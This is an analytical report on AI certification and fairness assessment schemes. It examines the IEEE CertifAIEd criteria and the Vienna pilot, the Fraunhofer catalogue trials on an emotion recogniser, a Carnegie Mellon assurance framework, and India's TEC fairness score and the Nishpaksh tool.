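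The specification doesn't set a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups, so the vendor chooses its own thresholds and justifies them. If it chose 0.6 as the lowest acceptable impact ratio, a tool with a ratio of 0.7 would not trigger an intervention. An assessor could reject the vendor's reasons for choosing 0.6, and so has somewhat more power than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own criteria. But two assessors might well disagree about what counts as a good reason.

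Even a well-meant threshold should have a statistical basis. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and the software gives every applicant the same 30% chance of selection. By luck alone, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 30% of months, so a trigger based on one bad month would cause frequent false alarms. Waiting for three bad months in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about 3% for any three-month period, but real bias could then continue for a quarter before anyone stepped in. IEEE lets vendors base triggers on the number of instances or on their duration, so a good justification for either choice would include this sort of calculation.

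### Evidence for transparency

The *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* (IEEE, 2022) requires vendors to tell users they are dealing with an AI system, let them opt out, and give them an effective way to challenge its decisions. The evidence could be a pop-up notice, a button for reaching a human, and an appeals procedure. Applied to the ranking software, this would let applicants ask for a person to read their CV and contest a rejection, neither of which ISO/IEC 42001 guarantees. However, applicants may not count as "users". The bias specification defines end users as the people the system affects, but the transparency specification has no such definition, so a vendor might count only recruiters.

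Another requirement is to log the system's outcome for every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit. The vendor submits the logs, accuracy figures and audit reports. An auditor who could match the logs with applicants' sex and race could calculate real selection rates instead of relying on the vendor's tests.

IEEE also forbids vendors to use trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency. As evidence of compliance, vendors provide a document explaining any compromises. The bias specification has a related rule against using intellectual property to block investigations into bias. Taken literally, this is a demanding promise for a vendor whose business depends on a secret model, but much would depend on which compromises the assessor accepted.

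Elsewhere, the evidence doesn't match the requirement very well. One transparency requirement is to avoid bias and discrimination in the system's design, but the evidence listed for it is mainly consent forms, opt-outs and notices. A vendor could supply all of these without comparing the system's results for any two groups. Another item requires the "presence" of transparency-related legal cases, but the evidence listed for it is their absence. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but an awkward one, because assessors are supposed to apply the document precisely.

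### A score of 3 out of 5

Assessors score most requirements from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Excels baseline requirements |
| 4 | Sustains baseline requirements |
| 3 | Meets baseline requirements (usual pass mark) |
| 2 | Needs improvement |
| 1 | Does not meet requirements |

IEEE may require more than a 3 when the risk is particularly high. The requirement on local context has its own scale, from 0 for nonconformance to 2 for conformance.

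There is also a top-level finding, either "no critical findings" or "areas requiring attention for improvement". For the governance requirement, IEEE labels the second a fail. Taken literally, that would fail almost every product, since an assessor can nearly always think of an improvement. A fail must therefore depend on whether a finding is "critical", a term the specification does not define.

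The overall score is an "aggregate" of the lower-level scores, but IEEE gives no formula. Suppose the ranking software scores 4 on five of the six bias factors that use the five-point scale, and 2 on monitoring. A simple average would be about 3.7, a comfortable pass, even though the vendor might not notice if the software became biased after release. Certification would depend on whether the certifier considers the monitoring problem critical. Buyers should ask for the individual scores, because an average can hide a failure on the factor they care about.

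### "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD"

The IEEE name carries weight because its standards go through a formal consensus process. The CertifAIEd criteria come from an expert group and have not been through that process, and IEEE labels both the bias and transparency specifications "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It also offers them "AS IS" and "WITH ALL FAULTS", but legal disclaimers tend to be sweeping, so this wording is no sign that IEEE doubts the content.

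IEEE SA's marketing paper *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* gives a different impression, promising "external validation" that certified systems "meet recognized international standards". A buyer who wants conformity with an actual standard would have to look elsewhere, for example to IEEE 7003-2024, the standard on algorithmic bias that IEEE published in January 2025. StandICT.eu's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* lists possible elements from P7003, the project that produced that standard, including benchmarking procedures and criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias.

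### The Vienna pilot

Wien Energie, the energy supplier in the Wiener Stadtwerke group, receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. An employee used to skim each one and sort it into one of about 15 categories so that it reached the right team. At just under 30 seconds per email, this took one person a full working day. From 2019, the group developed a classifier to do the sorting, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. A person still reads every email and decides how to reply.

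The main public account of the certification is *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*, a post on the IEEE SA blog by Dietmar Schabus, the Wiener Stadtwerke data scientist who developed the classifier. The post is clear about the procedure, but Schabus had an interest in the outcome, and so did IEEE SA, which needed a first success for its scheme.

The process had five steps:

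1. Wiener Stadtwerke explained the classifier to five IEEE experts, including its data, its design and its effects on people and processes in the organisation.
2. The experts rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, such as transparency, dignity and the avoidance of discrimination. The ratings pointed to accountability as the most relevant criteria set. They also put the classifier in a low risk class, so only part of that set applied.
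3. IEEE SA sent Wiener Stadtwerke 43 criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis and the handling of false positives. Others concerned the organisation, such as human authority and the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference".
4. Wiener Stadtwerke gathered evidence for all 43, including software details, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisation charts, and put it into a 150-page Case for Ethics.
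5. IEEE SA returned a report with the experts' feedback on how far each criterion was fulfilled and what could be better, and confirmed that the case justified certification.

As Schabus describes it, the same panel rated the risks and gave feedback on the finished case. This is weaker than the current arrangement, in which a separate certifier reviews the assessor's work, though five people are less likely than one to overlook something.

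### What the certificate left out

The certificate covers part of one of the four criteria sets. The panel considered transparency and discrimination when it rated the 26 values, but its risk ratings were expert estimates of what could go wrong. The full criteria would have required evidence of what the classifier did.

Leaving out the bias set was defensible. If the classifier puts an email in the wrong category, a person still reads it and can pass it on, so the customer usually suffers only a delay. But the delays could affect some groups more than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 daily emails come from people who write German as a second language, and the classifier misroutes 15% of theirs and 5% of everyone else's. It would be right 94% of the time overall, but emails from second-language writers would be three times as likely to be delayed.

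Wiener Stadtwerke could have checked this with little work. At 30 seconds each, one person could read 2,000 already categorised emails in about 17 hours and mark the ones that seemed to come from second-language writers. If the classifier had not been trained on those emails, a gap as large as the one above would show up clearly. The company may have done something like this, since error analysis was among the criteria, but Schabus gives no error rates, overall or for any group.

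The Vienna classifier may also have had an earlier bias assessment. The bibliography of the bias specification lists a draft report from September 2019, produced under the scheme's former name, on bias in the "categorization of customer e-mails". The subject fits, but the entry doesn't include the company's name, and Schabus doesn't mention the report.

Later descriptions make the certificate sound broader than it was. According to IEEE's European website, Vienna became the first city in the world to earn the mark, which could suggest that the assessment covered the city's use of AI in general. *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* links the city's decision to seek certification to its concern for data security and data protection. These topics fit most naturally under the privacy criteria, which the pilot did not use.

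### The written case as evidence

The Case for Ethics is the most distinctive part of the scheme. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power have long written similar documents, called safety cases, in which they argue, with evidence, that a system is safe. Wiener Stadtwerke's central claim was that the classifier and its use are "ethically unproblematic".

A written case has an advantage over a pile of documents because the vendor has to explain what each document is supposed to prove. The ranking software's vendor might claim that the software does not disadvantage women, argue that selection rates stayed within its limit in every release, and attach the test reports. A reviewer can then question a particular step, such as whether the applicants in the test data resemble current applicants. The reviewer would have much less to question if the vendor had only answered "Yes, we test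 for bias" on a questionnaire.

The main drawback is that the vendor chooses the evidence, whereas a SOC 2 auditor picks which releases to examine. If the vendor had tested only nine of its 12 releases, it could submit nine good reports, and the certifier would have to notice that three were missing. The certifier could reduce this risk by asking for the full list of releases and choosing some at random, but IEEE SA's descriptions of the process don't mention sampling.

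A 150-page case for 43 criteria averages about three and a half pages per criterion, including the general description of the system. That is enough to explain a policy and show a few screenshots, but a serious analysis of errors across groups could take several times that space. This length seems proportionate for a low-risk email sorter, but a hiring tool would need far more.

The blog post doesn't include Wiener Stadtwerke's case, the 26 values or the 43 criteria. A reader who was considering the framework commented to ask for both lists and the full report. Companies have good reasons to withhold software details and meeting minutes, but they could publish the claims, the scores and a list of the evidence without revealing much. SOC 2 reports at least give customers the auditor's tests and results.

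### How many products have the mark?

IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification* advertises a public registry of certified products but does not give a total, so it is hard to tell how widely vendors use the scheme. *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd*, also from IEEE SA, lists about 300 assessors in countries from Brazil to Malaysia. IEEE SA has publicised far fewer certifications, and the two most prominent are for the Vienna classifier and ThinQ ON, a smart-home hub from LG Electronics.

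IEEE SA's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* calls ThinQ ON the world's first AI product to receive the certification, but Wiener Stadtwerke's classifier passed in 2021. IEEE SA may consider the Vienna project a pilot, or the classifier a system rather than a product.

The independence of LG's certification is also open to question. LG AI Research, which belongs to the same corporate group as LG Electronics, became an authorised assessor in 2024. IEEE SA writes that its collaboration with LG AI Research "supported" the certification of ThinQ ON, but does not say outright who carried out the assessment. If LG AI Research did, the group assessed its own product, and the only third-party check was IEEE SA's final review, which IEEE SA describes as independent and multi-stage.

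Since 2026, buyers have also had to distinguish the certification mark from a similar label, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* explains that a licensed individual assessor gives the product a "basic review", which does not meet the requirements for certification. These products go into a separate registry. The assessor pays IEEE SA $999 a year for the licence, and the vendor pays $499 a year for each listing. To move up to full certification, the vendor pays a one-time fee of $2,999, less the listing fee. Customers who are shown only the logo could easily think that an assessed product is already certified.

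## Trial certifications by researchers

Certification bodies rarely publish the evidence behind a decision, so outsiders can't check it. Researchers have more reason to publish, and two groups have described in detail how they assessed real AI systems. A group in Austria tested a facial emotion recogniser from an art installation against part of a German assessment catalogue. The software failed on fairness in 2025 and passed in 2026, after the researchers had rebuilt it themselves. A group at Carnegie Mellon University in the US designed its own method for third-party assessments and tried it on two systems. These trials didn't lead to any certificates, but the papers contain more of the assessors' reasoning than a buyer normally sees.

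### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The Austrian group used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, which runs to more than 160 pages. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it both for developers building a product and for assessors examining one. It covers products based on machine learning and has six dimensions:

- fairness: whether the product puts anyone at an unjustified disadvantage
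- autonomy and control: how much the system decides alone, and whether people know enough about it to stay in charge
- transparency: whether users and experts can understand how it works and why it gave a particular result
- reliability: how accurate it is, how well it copes with poor input, and whether it judges its own uncertainty realistically
- safety and security: accidents, failures and attacks
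- data protection: personal data and trade secrets

An assessment starts with a protection-requirement analysis, which rates the harm the product could do in each dimension as low, medium or high. Dimensions rated low need no further assessment. Reliability can't be rated low, because that would mean errors didn't matter and random answers would be just as good. The table shows the remaining steps for the fairness dimension, using the applicant-ranking software as an example.

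| Step | What the catalogue asks for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk analysis | The groups at risk, and which kinds of unequal treatment are justified | Women and older applicants are at risk; favouring relevant experience is justified |
| Criteria | A fairness metric and a target interval, with reasons for both | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group |
| Measures | What the developer did to the data, the model, the surrounding software and the product in use | Rebalanced training data; tests on new applicants; monthly monitoring |
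| Overall assessment | A comparison of the results with the criteria, including any shortfalls | The ratio for applicants over 55 is 0.74, so the assessor records a shortfall |
| Summary | A judgement on the remaining risk in the dimension | The assessor decides whether the product can pass despite the shortfall |
| Cross-dimensional assessment | Trade-offs between dimensions | A fairer ranking may agree less closely with past hiring decisions |

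Shortfalls don't automatically fail a product, and the catalogue sets no thresholds of its own, because a limit that suited one product would be too strict or too lax for another. For fairness, it lists 19 possible definitions, and developers who use a different one must justify their choice. Poretschkin and colleagues criticise Germany's AIC4 for not specifying its requirements on risks such as bias or how to tell whether a system meets them. Their own catalogue is more concrete because the developer has to commit to a metric and a number, though the developer still chooses the number, as under IEEE's criteria.

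The evidence consists of documents, test reports and descriptions of processes. To meet the fairness criteria, a developer has to test the model on data it wasn't trained on, and then test the whole application. An assessor may rely on the developer's reports or run independent tests, which Poretschkin and colleagues say give a higher level of assurance.

The catalogue generally assumes one AI component per product and doesn't cover how several components interact. Fraunhofer has since applied the approach to products built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants, in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024).

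### The first attempt

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) chose RIOT, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer, for a trial certification. RIOT shows a film of a riot that changes with the viewer's emotions. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, and software called EmoPy classifies the expression. The researchers chose RIOT because the code is public and the EU AI Act can treat emotion recognition as high-risk.

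Nobody was developing EmoPy any more, so the researchers had no team to supply missing documents, although the former lead developer answered some questions. They used code, articles, a TED talk and a video as the system's documentation. They still couldn't find out which version of the model the installation used or which emotions it could recognise, so they assumed that it was EmoPy's best-performing model and that it distinguished anger, fear, calm and surprise. This was reasonable in an academic exercise, but a commercial assessor would have to stop at that point, because a certificate for an assumed model might not cover the real one.

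The researchers rated four dimensions as medium risk and two, transparency and safety, as low. To keep the trial manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness. They judged that reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation. Fairness could not be certified without major improvements, because the developers had not defined a fairness metric or identified the groups that might be at a disadvantage. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025), a shorter version of the study, adds that the researchers therefore did not calculate any fairness metrics themselves. Since nobody had checked for bias, the verdict does not show whether there was any.

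The trial provides almost no information about transparency. The authors gave it a low rating because a lack of it would not make the installation much less safe or useful, so under the catalogue they could skip it. The catalogue covers whether visitors know that software is reading their emotions under a different dimension, autonomy and control, which the authors rated medium but didn't examine. An assessor could thus follow the catalogue correctly and still leave out most of what the public would call transparency by rating the potential harm as low.

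Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with some questions that nearly repeat each other. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls it the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but criticizes it for making developers look through all six dimensions to check that they have done everything necessary for their data.

The alternatives had other drawbacks. TÜV Austria, a testing company, had published only a summary of its catalogue, so other assessors couldn't use it. A guide by the public audit offices of five European countries groups its questions by topic and comes with a spreadsheet, but assessors seem to need more expertise to use it because its structure is looser.

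### What the documents had not shown

In January 2026, the same three researchers published *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They had rebuilt EmoPy's model from its published description to test and improve it. The rebuilt baseline classified 53.88% of faces correctly, which is poor but more than twice as accurate as guessing among four emotions. Testing also showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27% and its entropy was 1.38, a problem that the original documentation did not indicate.

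Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers. If the model gives the four emotions probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the entropy is −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄). It ranges from 0, when the model gives one emotion 100%, to ln 4, or about 1.386, when it gives each emotion 25%. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, so its probabilities were almost even. EmoPy's documentation had reported accuracy and which emotions the model confused with one another. Both depend only on the model's top answer, so neither could show that the other answers were almost as probable.

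The baseline's top answer was right 54% of the time, so its answers weren't really random, but its confidence scores were nearly useless. An installation could, for example, ignore the webcam whenever the model's confidence is low, but this would not work with a model whose confidence is low for every face.

The low confidence may come partly from the training method. The researchers trained the baseline with cosine proximity loss, which depends on the proportions between the model's four raw outputs but not on their size. Softmax, the usual formula for turning raw outputs into probabilities, is very sensitive to size. Outputs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a top confidence of 27%, while outputs 30 times as large give 87%, with the same answer and training loss. If the researchers used softmax, the 27% may reflect the scale of the outputs more than what the model had learned.

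They also tested a reconstruction rather than the software that ran in the installation. Their 2025 paper lists 15,640 adjustable parameters for the original model, while their 2026 paper lists about 1,700 for the baseline. They accept that the two may behave differently in some cases, so it is uncertain whether the original had the same problem with confidence.

### The improved model

The researchers then built a larger model and trained it on more photographs, including altered ones that imitated dim light, headscarves and caps. They also needed the sex, race and age of the people in the photographs. The original data didn't include these, so they used FairFace, software that estimates all three from a face.

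| | Baseline | Improved model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by sex | Not reported | 69.78% for women, 66.22% for men |
| Accuracy by race (the dataset's categories) | Not reported | Nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American faces |
| Accuracy by age | Not reported | Over 68% for people under 70, 45.61% for people of 70 and over |

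Some of the increase in accuracy may come from the photographs rather than the model, because the researchers added a third collection of images and halved the number of calm faces. They also count the rise in confidence as an improvement, but the new model appears to be overconfident. If 78.7% is its average confidence over all the test images, it should be right about 79% of the time, but it is right only 68% of the time. The catalogue covers unrealistic estimates of uncertainty under reliability, so an independent assessor could have recorded this as a shortfall.

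The gaps of 3.56 percentage points by sex and 7.85 by race depend on FairFace's labels. Random labelling errors make groups look more alike than they are. If there were equally many men and women and FairFace mislabelled 10% of each, a true gap of 4.5 points would be measured as about 3.6.

### Why it passed

The new model met the researchers' minimum accuracy of 60% overall but fell well short of it for people aged 70 and over. Its accuracy for them was at least 22 points lower than for younger people. The paper nevertheless describes the gaps as "within acceptable bounds across all tested categories" and concludes that the system meets the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

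The researchers say they left the age gap as it was because they couldn't find more training photographs of people over 70 and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be closed before certification for other uses.

A shortage of photographs explains the gap but doesn't make it fairer. The argument about the audience is better, because a misread face in an art installation only sends the film in the wrong direction. But the catalogue lists age as a typical ground for discrimination. It also calls for an account of how the surrounding software deals with weaknesses found in testing, and a list of settings where the product should not be used. The researchers could have given visitors a manual way to steer the film, or stated that the assessment did not cover visitors over 70, so that readers would know the pass was narrower than it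 looked.

The researchers who assessed the system also built it, chose the limits and decided which groups mattered, so the result is a first-party declaration. They say an independent assessment would add validation. In 2025 they failed an earlier version built by others, and they later passed a new version they had built themselves. The change of verdict is not suspicious in itself, because the new version was better and had data on sex, race and age that the old one lacked. But an outside assessor with no attachment to the model would probably have asked harder questions about people over 70.

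The paper also doesn't state the largest acceptable gap between groups, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 7.85 points passed easily or barely. Under a ten-point limit, fixed in advance and applied to every group, the results for sex and race would have passed and those for age would have failed.

The age result is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The smallest test that could produce a score of 45.61% is one with 57 photographs and 26 correct answers. If there were only 57, the true accuracy for older people could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 59%. That whole range is below the 60% minimum, but it is so wide that an assessor should ask how many people each group's result is based on.

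A vendor of hiring software could similarly argue that few applicants are over 60, that data on them is scarce, and that its customers mostly recruit graduates. Even if all of this is true, older applicants would still lose jobs because of it. Poretschkin and colleagues say the fairness dimension is particularly relevant in selecting job applicants, so an assessor should be much less willing to accept the argument for hiring software.

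### Documents and technical tests

The two trials help show how far an assessor can rely on documents. An assessor could fail EmoPy on fairness from documents alone, because a missing metric is easy to spot, but could not tell from them which group the software worked worst for, or by how much. If the reconstruction resembles the original, the documents were also misleading about reliability, because the model looked nearly certifiable until someone examined its confidence scores.

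Autischer and colleagues attribute this partly to the catalogue, which they say focuses on documentation and never directly addresses the code. This criticism is a little unfair, because the catalogue requires test reports and has a separate risk area for uncertainty. A developer who followed it closely would have had to report on the model's confidence. The catalogue's weakness is that the assessor may accept the developer's report without running the product, and in 2025 there was no developer to write one.

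Relying on documents lets a vendor keep its code secret. Autischer and colleagues suggest adding technical checkpoints to the catalogue, many of which would not require access to the code. To find the problem with confidence, an assessor would need only a few hundred photographs and the model's four probabilities for each.

Two of the three researchers have since worked on how the catalogue might apply to job matching. In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose a test for software that interviews candidates and extracts their skills. The assessor replaces gendered expressions in an interview transcript, runs the software again and compares the two lists of skills. If "electrical engineering" disappears when the candidate sounds female, the software is responding to gender. The test doesn't require data on real candidates'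 sex, which many vendors lack. But software could pass it and still disadvantage women, for example by undervaluing skills that more women than men have.

Forster and colleagues also distinguish between findings that must stop the process and findings that the system only logs. A fairness result beyond a preset limit would block a recommendation until the system had produced a better one. If the limit covered age, this rule would have prevented the emotion recogniser's developers from accepting the age gap after they saw it. Forster and colleagues have not yet built or tested the complete system, and they leave the choice of limits open.

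### A prototype for third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that existing tools tend to examine either a company's processes or its product's results, and that few come with evidence that they work. The researchers use "assurance" to mean an assessment that covers both, takes place throughout development and aims at improvement more than punishment.

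Their framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should be involved at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring. An interview guide has questions for six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A maturity matrix describes four grades of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", which the assessor applies separately to process and outcomes. The last part is a template for the report.

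The overall result is one of four: the system follows best practice, meets only baseline expectations, falls below them, or cannot be judged because the assessor did not get enough access. The last is similar to an accountant declining to give an opinion. Without that option, an assessor might feel pressure to grade a system on too little evidence.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people at a private firm about its abandoned tool for tagging business documents, and seven at a public agency about a system, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance. They also presented the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, most of them from finance and the car industry. The table compares the group's five design requirements with what happened in the trials.

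| Requirement | How the framework addresses it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examine both process and outcomes | Separate grades for each | The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system |
| Cover all stages and everyone involved | Responsibility matrix and interviews by role | Interviews revealed problems at several stages, but included nobody from an affected community |
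| Give clear instructions | Set questions and written descriptions of each grade | Experts expected it to be easy to learn; some non-technical staff struggled with the questions |
| Recommend concrete improvements | The next grade up serves as advice | Nobody has followed an organisation over time to see whether it improved |
| Provide evidence that the method works | The two pilots and six expert interviews | Encouraging but early, as the authors acknowledge |

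The interviews were useful for finding out why a project had gone wrong. At the private firm, managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never used the tool. At the public agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model's decisions affected people later on but had no way to find out. A test of the model alone would probably have missed both problems.

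The missing outcome data is a serious gap, particularly for fairness, because interviews with staff can't establish whether a housing system gives equally needy people from different groups the same chance of help. On the framework's own scale, an assessor with no data, code or performance results might have to report insufficient access.

The test of the method was also not very demanding. The researchers used their first interviews at the private firm to design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same firm, so it was likely to fit. The experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, without using it themselves. Some warned that assessors might disagree, and the study did not measure how often they would. A simple next step would be to have two assessors grade the same system independently. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, helped fund the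 research and could benefit if such assessments became common.

One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment, partly because internal teams know the business and the system better. Other experts mentioned the time and money required. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited resources start with an assessment at the planning stage, when problems are cheapest to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there to explain them. An assessment at that stage might have saved the private firm the money it spent on its tagging tool, but it could not reveal a gap like the one for people over 70, because there is no model to test yet.

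## India's standard for rating fairness

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, publishes a voluntary standard for testing whether an AI system treats groups of people alike. The assessor chooses the fairness metrics, but the standard then combines them into a single score, where 1 is perfect. In principle, a buyer could compare two hiring tools by their scores, as shoppers compare fridges by their energy ratings.

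TEC issued a draft in December 2022, according to the Indian technology industry association nasscom (2023). It released the final version, TEC 57050:2023, the following July, according to OpenGov Asia. TEC normally writes standards for telecoms equipment. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) gives a telecoms reason for TEC's interest in fairness: AI that manages a 6G network could give some regions or types of device worse access. But the method would work equally well for a bank's loan model or the applicant-ranking software. Two of the paper's three authors work at TEC, so its account of the standard is well informed but not independent.

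### Risk, metrics and tests

An assessment starts with a questionnaire that the vendor answers about its data, its model and the conditions in which people use the product. The answers place the product at high, medium or low risk of bias. The risk level affects how much test data the assessment needs, how varied the data should be and how much risk is acceptable. A vendor that plays down its risks could therefore face an easier test, a weakness the standard shares with IEEE's ethical profiling.

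The assessor should next choose metrics and thresholds that suit the product's use. For the ranking software, an assessor might compare the shares of qualified women and qualified men that it selects, and set a limit of five percentage points on the gap. The assessor then calculates the metrics, reviews the company's process and tests scenarios that could come up in real use. Agarwal and Nene add that the standard includes a template for the final report.

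The ranking software's vendor would probably have to supply:

- answers to the questionnaire, and an account of the product's purpose, design and intended use
- a table of past applicants showing who was qualified, along with each person's protected attributes, such as sex or caste
- the software's decision on each applicant, or access to run it
- the training data, if the vendor is willing to share them

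The standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only tabular data. It would cover the ranking software if the software scored columns such as years of experience and exam results, but not if the vendor switched to a language model that reads whole CVs. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the standard to images, text and large language models. One of their suggested tests swaps "he" and "she" in the input, much like the test Forster and colleagues proposed for interview software.

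### The mathematics of the score

Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) proposed the score in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, about 18 months before TEC released the standard. Avinash Agarwal, the first author, works at TEC. The standard includes both the paper's bias index for each protected attribute and its fairness score for the whole system.

For each attribute, the assessor divides people into a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group and calculates several metrics. The authors used five in their experiments. Two describe the training data and three describe the model's decisions. If *M*₁ to *M*ₙ are the results and *M*₁′ to *M*ₙ′ are their ideal values, the bias index is

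BI = √[((*M*₁ − *M*₁′)² + … + (*M*ₙ − *M*ₙ′)²) / *n*]

If the system has *m* protected attributes, the fairness score is

FS = 1 − √[(BI₁² + … + BIₘ²) / *m*]

Suppose the ranking software's vendor has balanced its training data so that past selection rates are equal by sex and by caste. In the test, the software selects 78% of qualified men and 74% of qualified women. It also selects 56% of qualified applicants from the Scheduled Castes and 80% of other qualified applicants. The Scheduled Castes are the official category for castes that Indian society treated as untouchable. The software treats unqualified applicants alike regardless of sex or caste. The table ignores the direction of each gap, which doesn't affect the squared value.

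| Metric | What it compares | Ideal | Sex | Caste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity difference | Shares with a good outcome in the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disparate impact | The same two shares, as a ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Shares of qualified people selected | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference | Shares of unqualified people selected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
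| Average odds difference | The average of the two differences above | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| **Bias index** | | **0** | **0.02** | **0.12** |

For caste, the index is √[(0.24² + 0.12²) / 5] = 0.12. The fairness score is 1 − √[(0.02² + 0.12²) / 2], or about 0.91.

The paper uses a tolerance of 10%, which assessors can narrow or widen for a particular use. At 10%, an index of up to 0.1 counts as unbiased and a score of at least 0.9 counts as fair. The ranking software passes, although it rejects 44% of qualified Scheduled Caste applicants and 20% of other qualified applicants.

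A buyer who saw both indices would at least notice that caste was over the limit. But even the caste index of 0.12 makes a 24-point gap look small, because the three perfect results for caste pull the index down. Squaring the indices helps a little, since a simple average would have given a score of 0.93. But the vendor could still raise its score to 0.94, without changing the software, by also testing two attributes on which the software showed no gap.

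### How the score behaves on real data

The paper's results show the same weakness. The first model, trained on a German dataset of loan applicants, scored 0.896, just below the limit. A second model, trained after the data was balanced by sex, scored 0.914 and so counted as fair. But balancing the training data automatically gives the first two metrics their ideal values, and the improvement in the score came entirely from those two. If the index is recalculated from only the three metrics that describe the model's decisions, it rises from 0.104 to 0.112, so the decisions had become slightly less equal. Among bad credit risks, men were 17 percentage points more likely than women to get a favourable result. The original dataset has only 1,000 people, and the models were tested on 15% of the data, so the small rise in the index may be chance.

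Using fewer metrics can also raise a score. A model that predicts which health insurance customers will want car insurance scored 0.888 on all five metrics together, but would score 0.991 on just the three that don't need the training data. Under the proposed procedure, a vendor may withhold its training data if the certificate states that the assessor could not check them. The assessor should then use test data that are close to unbiased, which would change the result somewhat. Even so, a vendor might turn a narrow fail into a nearly perfect score by withholding the data. These figures suggest that the score can't be used to compare systems assessed with different metrics, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it can.

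The paper acknowledges that someone could manipulate the choice of attributes and groups. Its two-group formula also hides differences within each group. One experiment compared white people with everyone else, so good results for Asian people could have offset bad results for Black people. This is a serious limitation in India because caste has many more than two groups.

As a safeguard, the assessor also checks each metric against the tolerance band. The 24-point gap in the example would be well outside it, but the authors don't specify whether one such result is enough to refuse a certificate.

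### Nishpaksh, the testing tool

IIIT Delhi, a university, worked with TEC to develop a tool for carrying out the assessment, named Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"). India's IT ministry funded it, and IIIT Delhi has published the code. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) describe the tool in *Nishpaksh*. Like the standard, it supports only supervised models and tabular data.

Nishpaksh's questionnaire covers seven areas, including data, deployment and human oversight, and rates each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). A company that uses standard methods and considers only performance, not bias, would get a medium risk rating. The tool then calculates the metrics with 95% confidence intervals, which help readers see when a gap could be due to chance. The vendor can use the resulting report to certify itself or give it to an outside auditor.

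Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on the COMPAS data about reoffending, using three models they had trained themselves: a "fair" baseline, one with racial bias and one with gender bias. The results raise doubts about the calculations:

- The tool measures a model's distance from the baseline model instead of from the ideal values. The baseline had larger gaps than the racial-bias model on all five reported metrics. By the tool's formula, the baseline's bias index is 0 and the racial-bias model's is about 0.20. Measured from the ideal values, they would be 0.38 and 0.18, so the "fair" model would look worse.
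- The figures for one metric, equalized odds, are half of what the paper's own formula gives.
- The tool divides the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, while the 2022 paper does the reverse. If the rates are 60% and 30%, the ratio is 2 in one case and 0.5 in the other, and the first is twice as far from the ideal value of 1.

Some of these problems may be mistakes in the paper rather than the software. The paper also doesn't state which attribute the baseline's figures refer to, so the comparison with the racial-bias model may involve different attributes. Because the code is public, an assessor can check it against a worked example before relying on a score. Testing the tool on Indian data would also be useful. Prakash and colleagues mention caste as a reason for assessing fairness differently in India, but neither they nor the 2022 paper tested for caste bias.

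### Who would issue the ratings

Agarwal and Nene report proposals for leading universities to set up labs that would assess products for vendors who volunteer. They argue that universities are less likely than companies to have commercial conflicts of interest. In OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*, an official from IIIT Delhi's AI centre similarly describes academia as an impartial partner for TEC. A university would still need funding for the work, and IIIT Delhi might be slow to suspect errors in a tool it developed.

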